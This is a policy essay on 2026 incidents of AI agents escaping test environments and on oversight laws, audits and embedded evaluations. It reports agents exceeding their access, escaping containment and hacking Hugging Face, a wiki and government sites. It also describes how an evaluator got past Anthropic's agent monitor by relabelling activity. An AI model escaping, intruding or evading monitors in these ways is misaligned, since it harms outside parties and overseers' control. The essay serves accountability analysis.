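Nearly all of these incidents became known because an agent accessed someone else's computer. If a model writes a weak safety test for its successor, no outside security team gets an alert. The summer's disclosures are good evidence that the public can eventually learn of escapes, but much weaker evidence that it would ever learn of research decisions that never reach a network outside the company.

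### The case that these were ordinary security lapses

Some critics of the industry think the companies simply failed to secure their systems. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it unhelpfully gives software human qualities. Much of the evidence supports this view. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration", and the September escape at OpenAI also involved a configuration error. The hacks at three of the four companies came from one contractor's tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards because people had assumed the test environment would contain them. Amazon defended its coding agent Kiro in much the same way.

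But a lapse explains how an agent could leave better than it explains what the agent did afterwards. The evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment from OpenAI and published its analysis on 26 August. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, had expected to find that a few agents had got out, but the investigators found that 700 had worked together on the attack. To her, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. This is one researcher's impression, and METR's review left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it may understate or overstate the pattern.

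OpenAI has since partly moved away from the simplest version of the security argument. In November it concluded that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The escape of 20 September also happened two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, at a company that had strong reason to be careful.

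If the critics are right, the public has more reason to press the companies, because people made the decisions that mattered when they chose to rely on the test environment and relax the safeguards. The demand for legitimacy applies to these choices too, but talk of rogue agents can let executives avoid answering for the choices. The disclosures describe the agents' actions in some detail but rarely identify who approved the conditions under which the agents ran.

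### A resignation and calls to slow down

Attention was already rising in early August. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a columnist recalls talking to a researcher, Soares, who was baffled that so few journalists wrote about AI as a threat to human survival. The columnist had not written about it either, because it had seemed premature or alarmist, but the summer's incidents changed the columnist's mind.

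In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to *AISN #81*, the September 2026 newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning its models, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Coxon had an insider's authority, and the incidents gave people a reason to believe him. News of the wiki takeover arrived the same month as his resignation, so nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the incidents.

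By 12 September, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI planned to delay selling shares to the public (NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026)). Google's admission came within a week, followed by Albanese's announcement and OpenAI's disclosures about American government websites. On 29 September, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. The Senate held a hearing the next day.

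President Trump was less receptive. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. The White House did sign voluntary commitments with AI companies on 29 September.

### How long OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused its most advanced training twice. It announced the first slowdown on 18 August, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. The stoppage lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It advertised the model as better than Anthropic's best.

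OpenAI announced the second pause hours after its 25 September disclosures about government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI restarted on 1 October, the day after the Senate hearing and about five or six days after the announcement. If the pause began as early as the escape of 20 September, it lasted at most 11 days.

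The two pauses stopped this training for a total of between 19 and 25 days. During the second, OpenAI tightened security and barred its models in training from the internet. It also had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October under those tighter conditions.

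The public learned of the pause within a day, but Reuters did not report the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. In the meantime, anyone who relied on the September headlines would have believed that OpenAI's pause was still in effect, while legislators and campaigners were deciding how hard to press the company.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press called the release delayed, while *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had called off the October launch because the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. In November the company released a successor, which it described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

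OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run that rewards a model for its results. This requirement could outlast the pauses, and it would create a record of decisions that companies now make informally. OpenAI called its guidelines early, and the public would still not see these decisions if only employees read the documentation.

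### What Americans told pollsters

Three polls in the weeks around the pause found widespread worry about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and that most were worried about models acting on their own to harm people. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too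 fast*).

Earlier polls found similar results, so the incidents may not explain these figures. In May, two months before the Hugging Face attack became known, 71% told the Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026)). A Fox News poll of voters early in the year found that six in ten thought the use of AI was moving "too quickly" (Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026)). The apparent fall from 71% to 64% means little because the pollsters used different wording and samples. Quinnipiac's own polls are a better comparison, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

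The incidents probably changed how much attention people paid to AI more than what they thought of it. For months, millions of Americans had wanted AI to slow down but had no particular event, company or decision to object to. After July they had several. This supports the idea that exposure matters, though the desire for a slowdown could also have become politically important without the incidents, for instance because of jobs.

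None of these questions was about whether a human should make a particular decision. People who want slower progress might be content for an AI system to design experiments if it worked more slowly. The most popular specific proposal in the Quinnipiac poll, with 86% in favour, was to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This is a demand for oversight by specialists, which is closer to the rules on trading software than to a student's wish for a teacher to set her grade.

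Two other answers suggest that a human decision-maker would reassure people less than one might expect. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. And 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, the people most likely to be in charge of the decision. Promising a professional overseer raised ratings a lot in Waldman and Martin's surveys, but it might help an AI company less if the public already distrusts the overseer.

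### What moved the companies

OpenAI probably delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra more because its researchers had voiced safety concerns and the model had failed internal tests than because of public opinion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. A company that can't contain its agents also has a selfish reason to stop, because its own systems are the closest target.

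A company can always cite its own standards, but the wiki case suggests that those standards are not the whole explanation. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months, yet there is no public sign that it stopped training in response. Its first known halt this summer came after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The two incidents are not fully comparable, since attacking another company is more serious than taking over an old wiki, but they fit the view that companies do more about an incident once outsiders know of it.

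The cause of the second pause is also disputed. Condon reported for the Associated Press that it came hours after the government disclosures, which suggests OpenAI acted out of embarrassment. TechSpot notes that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September, which suggests an engineering problem. Both may have contributed, since the escape was a reason to stop training and a week of bad headlines was a reason to announce the pause publicly.

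Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technology experts, many of whom could follow the technical reports, and from a worried public. Altman and Amodei had also joined the calls for a slowdown. They may have meant it, but a chief executive who asks the whole industry to slow down gives up little if nobody else agrees. The same investors could favour both caution and speed, because bad publicity can make a share sale more difficult, while a new model makes the company more attractive. OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale at least gave it fewer reasons to hurry.

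Lawsuits are another source of pressure. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a lawsuit over Hugging Face. Foreign governments could also make demands that individual users couldn't. OpenAI briefed Canadian officials while it was still reviewing Transluce's findings.

Public pressure seems to have had the least effect on the pace of AI development. About 77% of Americans told pollsters they wanted development to stop or slow down, but only one company paused training, for less than four weeks. The public had more effect on containment. By 18 November, OpenAI said it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. Engineers, victims and regulators wanted this too, so the public deserves only part of the credit.

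### Europe's questions

The European Commission has more leverage than the public because its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed documents about the summer's hacks, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the requests on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face attack.

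Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. She added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". That remark is closer to a demand for legitimacy than anything in the American polls, though it came from an official and the requests concern safeguards.

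Bloomberg reported in early December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the European Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

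The AI Act may not cover the two hacks, because it exempts research activities and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. If a court sided with the companies, the Commission could still question them about models on the market but would have much less power to question them about models in development, even after one had broken into someone else's computers.

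## Laws, outside evaluators and insiders that open AI companies to view

European law may or may not cover models still in development, but two American states have created duties specifically for models that only a company's employees use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of it and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, and two have let evaluators work inside their offices.

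*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the state and European rules as they stood in January 2026. Most of the entries below on those rules come from it.

| Arrangement | What a company reveals about internal use | Who receives it | How soon | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments; serious safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Nobody independent |
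| RAISE Act | Much the same | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Nobody independent |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of its safety procedures; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office, which can request more |
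| White House accord | Whether its safety controls work | A committee of its own board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | The auditor |
| Embedded assessment | Whatever the agreement allows | The company, then usually the public after redactions | Set by the agreement | Evaluators inside the company |

### What the state laws require

Both state laws require a large AI developer to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The company must review those assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but it must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to someone else. So the public can read how a company assesses its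 internal models in general, but not what it concluded about any one of them.

State officials get only summaries of those conclusions, without the test results behind them. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking whether a summary is accurate. An official who reads that the risk from internal use is low can't tell how many tests the company ran. Even METR needed Anthropic's private risk report to see how much the public one left out, and a state official with only a summary may be no better able than the public to spot omissions. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only after someone detects it.

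New York, unlike California, also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. New York officials will know which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running.

Illinois has gone further on checking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state's law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI, lists all three states' laws as enacted. But the Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which leaves much of the safety plan to the company, so a company that faithfully followed a weak plan might pass.

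Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote *Trust but Verify* for another think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a year after California passed SB 53. They take a more hopeful view of the law. They think governments face a dilemma, because early rules may lock in bad policy but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this by relying on companies to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose evidence, and giving public bodies a part in verifying it.

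The Carnegie team calls the law, which is meant to let officials verify what companies tell them, "a critical first step", but thinks California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Kwon and Casper describe what the law lacks, but their analysis is closer to the Carnegie team's than it first appears, because the team is describing what officials could still build on the law.

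The Carnegie report also shows how small this field is. One of its writers now works at the California office that receives the companies' summaries, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. People who understand frontier AI are scarce, and many move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. These ties don't make the report's analysis wrong.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The three states' disclosure rules give officials no comparable power to block a model. But if Congress removed the states' reporting duties without replacing them, federal officials could have the power to stop a dangerous internal model and no way of learning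 that it existed.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper argue that these rules take their assumptions from product safety law, in which a company develops a product, then sells it, and the danger starts with the sale. An AI company can use a model without ever selling it, which leaves three gaps in the rules.

The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act both depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", and neither law defines the word. If 40 researchers try a new model for a week and 2,000 engineers then start to rely on it every day, the engineers' use is surely extensive. But neither law sets a number of people, hours or tasks at which the duty begins, so the company has to decide for itself.

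Checks at fixed dates also suit products that stay the same between releases, but internal models often change. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March it may be a very different system, though no single change seemed important enough to report. If each working day's changes made a model just 0.5% more capable, it would be about 35% more capable after 60 working days. The next summary might be due by then, but the company would already have been using the model for its research.

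The most serious gap is that only the company knows which internal models it has. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and model, but the department would first need to know which company to ask. A company could breach the act by running a very capable internal model for years, and officials might learn of it only if an employee told them or the company released the model.

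After Kwon and Casper wrote, the attack on Hugging Face showed that outsiders can also learn of an internal model when it breaks into someone else's computers.

One remedy they discuss is to base a company's duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or work with access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls it. Another is a numerical threshold, such as a limit on the total computing power a model may use before the company has to assess it. Officials could check a number more easily, though computing power is a poor guide to danger.

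### When EU law covers an unreleased model

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues on the legal website Lawfare that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. She quotes OpenAI's admission that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Kwon and Casper reach a similar reading of the Act, in roughly these steps:

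1. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use. Internal use can therefore count.
2. A company that gives a model tools, permissions and connections to its computers has built the model into an AI system.
3. According to Recital 97, a model built into such a system should count as being on the market, which brings in the rules for general-purpose models.
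4. The exemption in Article 2(6) covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Speeding up the development of a commercial product should not qualify.
5. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, but only before a system goes on the market or into service.

A company could argue that the EU AI Act does not cover some models it uses internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a model that designs experiments seems to fit that description. Recital 97 also excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided that they are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The AI Office could answer that a model that writes most of the code for the next product is essential to that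 product. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them.

Even if the AI Office wins, it might get less information than it wants. The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, requires detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect the office to receive only general descriptions of safety procedures for purely internal models, along with reports of serious incidents. This seems inconsistent with their third step, because if an internal model legally counts as being on the market, the company should owe a detailed report on it too.

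### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids some of these legal puzzles because it applies to training as well as deployment. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

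The accord contained no dates, so the companies agreed on some deadlines with the White House on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

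President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves", and reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considered it only "a start". The auditors will report to the board of the company that hired them. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law makes listed companies publish the audited accounts, and investors can sue if the accounts are false. The accord gives the public no comparable document.

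The accord still has some value. An outside auditor may find faults that the company's staff have missed, and directors who receive a written warning will have a harder time claiming later that they knew nothing. A new Congress could also turn the promises into law, a possibility the accord mentions.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

An auditor who sees only documents can miss a flaw in a working system. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, want evaluators to test the company's systems directly, interview its staff and read its internal records. The evaluators can then check the documents against what the staff and the systems do.

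METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The evaluator could avoid monitoring by changing a single setting that gave an agent's activity a different label. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some of the agents' helpers unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day.

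Outside evaluators miss a lot on short visits. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had planned on two, but went back to clear up questions. They couldn't question the model involved, and the attack was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

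Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators stay permanently. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, or roughly 450 working days a year, while METR's pilot at Anthropic took about 15. Permanent evaluators could check whether a repair still works after the next model arrives, and could start investigating an accident the same day. They might also grow too friendly with the staff, so the GovAI paper suggests having colleagues who don't work at the company review their findings.

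The paper recommends a detailed public report at least every three months, with evaluators deciding what goes into it. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether the missing material affected their conclusions. In practice, companies have been able to remove much more. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review, and Anthropic also made extensive redactions to METR's autumn report. Charnock and colleagues even discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings and disclose only that a review took place. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but people could easily mistake the existence of a review for a good result.

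Someone must also be able to act on what the evaluators find. Under the paper's proposal, a serious finding goes first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if nobody resolves it, and in exceptional cases to a government body. METR's public account of the pilot describes no such formal procedure. Anthropic repaired the monitoring bug quickly, but if it had refused, the evaluators would have had no agreed way to insist. Only a government could force a company to act, and according to the paper, companies may not agree to send findings to one while participation is voluntary.

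Voluntary access also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. Evaluators may find something embarrassing or useful to a plaintiff. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that admits no evaluators avoids this risk. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators whether or not its rivals do, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised employee-like access too. But Anthropic could still cancel part of METR's autumn review midway. A law requiring every frontier AI company to admit evaluators would remove the disadvantage and make such a cancellation harder.

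### Insiders and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees already have the access that evaluators must negotiate for. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns and to give monthly updates on their response to each one. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who notices that someone has switched off a safety test may not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Other laws protect workers who report lawbreaking, but a company that relaxes its own voluntary safeguard may not be breaking any law.

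SB 53's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who have the authority to deal with the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list.

This gap matters for a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

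The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied to it. The two accounts may even describe the same conduct, since a researcher who gives an evaluator more detail than the policy allows could be both breaking a confidentiality rule and doing useful safety work. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such rules because a company that can't control its secrets is less likely to give evaluators access.

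But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make employees more cautious. Embedded assessments depend on staff answering questions frankly, and Charnock and colleagues had already warned that employees might censor themselves with evaluators. An agreement between the company and the evaluator could reduce this problem by stating in advance what staff may discuss and protecting those who keep to those limits.

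Internal warnings can also fail when nobody outside hears of them. Basu cites a *New York Times* investigation, published ten days before OpenAI announced the dismissals, which reported that the company's executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If so, people inside OpenAI knew of risks that the public did not, but lacked the power to make executives act on them.

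### Two proposals for AI research

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, wants the law to cover research more directly. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, that the group's framework would require companies to disclose AI's role in developing new models, giving the federal government a closer view. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses in private as well as public releases.

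The proposal addresses the right decisions, but its value would depend on what companies had to report. A figure for AI's share of research progress would be easy to dispute, since Anthropic's staff disagree about the figure for their own company. It would be harder to misrepresent plain facts, such as when employees began using each internal model, whether the model may change training code or safety tests, and which of its changes a person reviews. Officials could compare these answers with the company's access records.

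Companies would object that even a confidential report can leak, and that their methods change too quickly for a form to capture. The second objection is weaker for facts such as a model's permissions, because a company has to decide on those before it can let the model work, and it could send officials a copy of the decision.

A more drastic proposal would allow companies to use only publicly released models in their AI research, which would rule out hidden models such as Anthropic's Model 2. Outside researchers could then study any model helping to build the next one, and employees would lose the head start they get from months of private access.

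The rule would have a serious drawback. A company with a model that was good at hacking or at designing biological weapons would have to give up the model's help with research or release it to everyone. Competition would push companies towards release, perhaps before they had finished testing. A country that adopted the rule alone might slow only its own companies.

The word "released" would also cause problems. Companies often use versions of their models internally that have fewer safeguards and will comply with any request. If the rule covered only the underlying model, a company could release a restricted version and use the unrestricted one for research. If it covered every version, safety researchers could not do research with an unreleased model they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Outsiders who can test a model also can't see what a company lets it do internally, where a model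 that seems harmless in a chat window could be rewriting safety tests.

A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. Companies could use an unreleased model for research once outside evaluators had tested it and seen its permissions. Someone outside the research team could then refuse the use, much as a broker's checks can stop an order before it reaches an exchange. The rule would need far more evaluators than exist today.

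### What confidential reports do for public pressure

Confidential reports can replace public pressure when the people who receive them can judge the evidence and stop any wrongdoing they find. Trading regulators nearly meet both conditions, since they can inspect a firm's orders and fine it. California's emergency office gets only a summary, and SB 53 gives it no power to forbid a company to use a model internally. Under the White House accord, the evidence goes to directors who can act but also owe their loyalty to the company. So far, reports about internal AI models replace rather little of the pressure an informed public might exert.

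These reports may be more useful for letting that pressure form later, though it may come too late to undo a decision about a model. Under SB 53, officials can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. Suppose a company tells California in January that its internal agents pose little risk, and in March one of them breaks into a hospital's computers. Legislators could ask to see the January summary and compare it with what the company knew at the time. Without a dated record, they would have to rely on the company's account of what it believed.

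From 2027 the emergency office must also publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but it will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which company's model caused each incident. The report will be enough to support a call for stricter laws, but not for customers, investors or voters to put pressure on a particular company.

Such reports could also weaken public pressure. A company that can truthfully say it reports to the state every three months may gain legitimacy, even if the official who reads the summary cannot check it. In Waldman and Martin's surveys, programs gained legitimacy from having a professional overseer.
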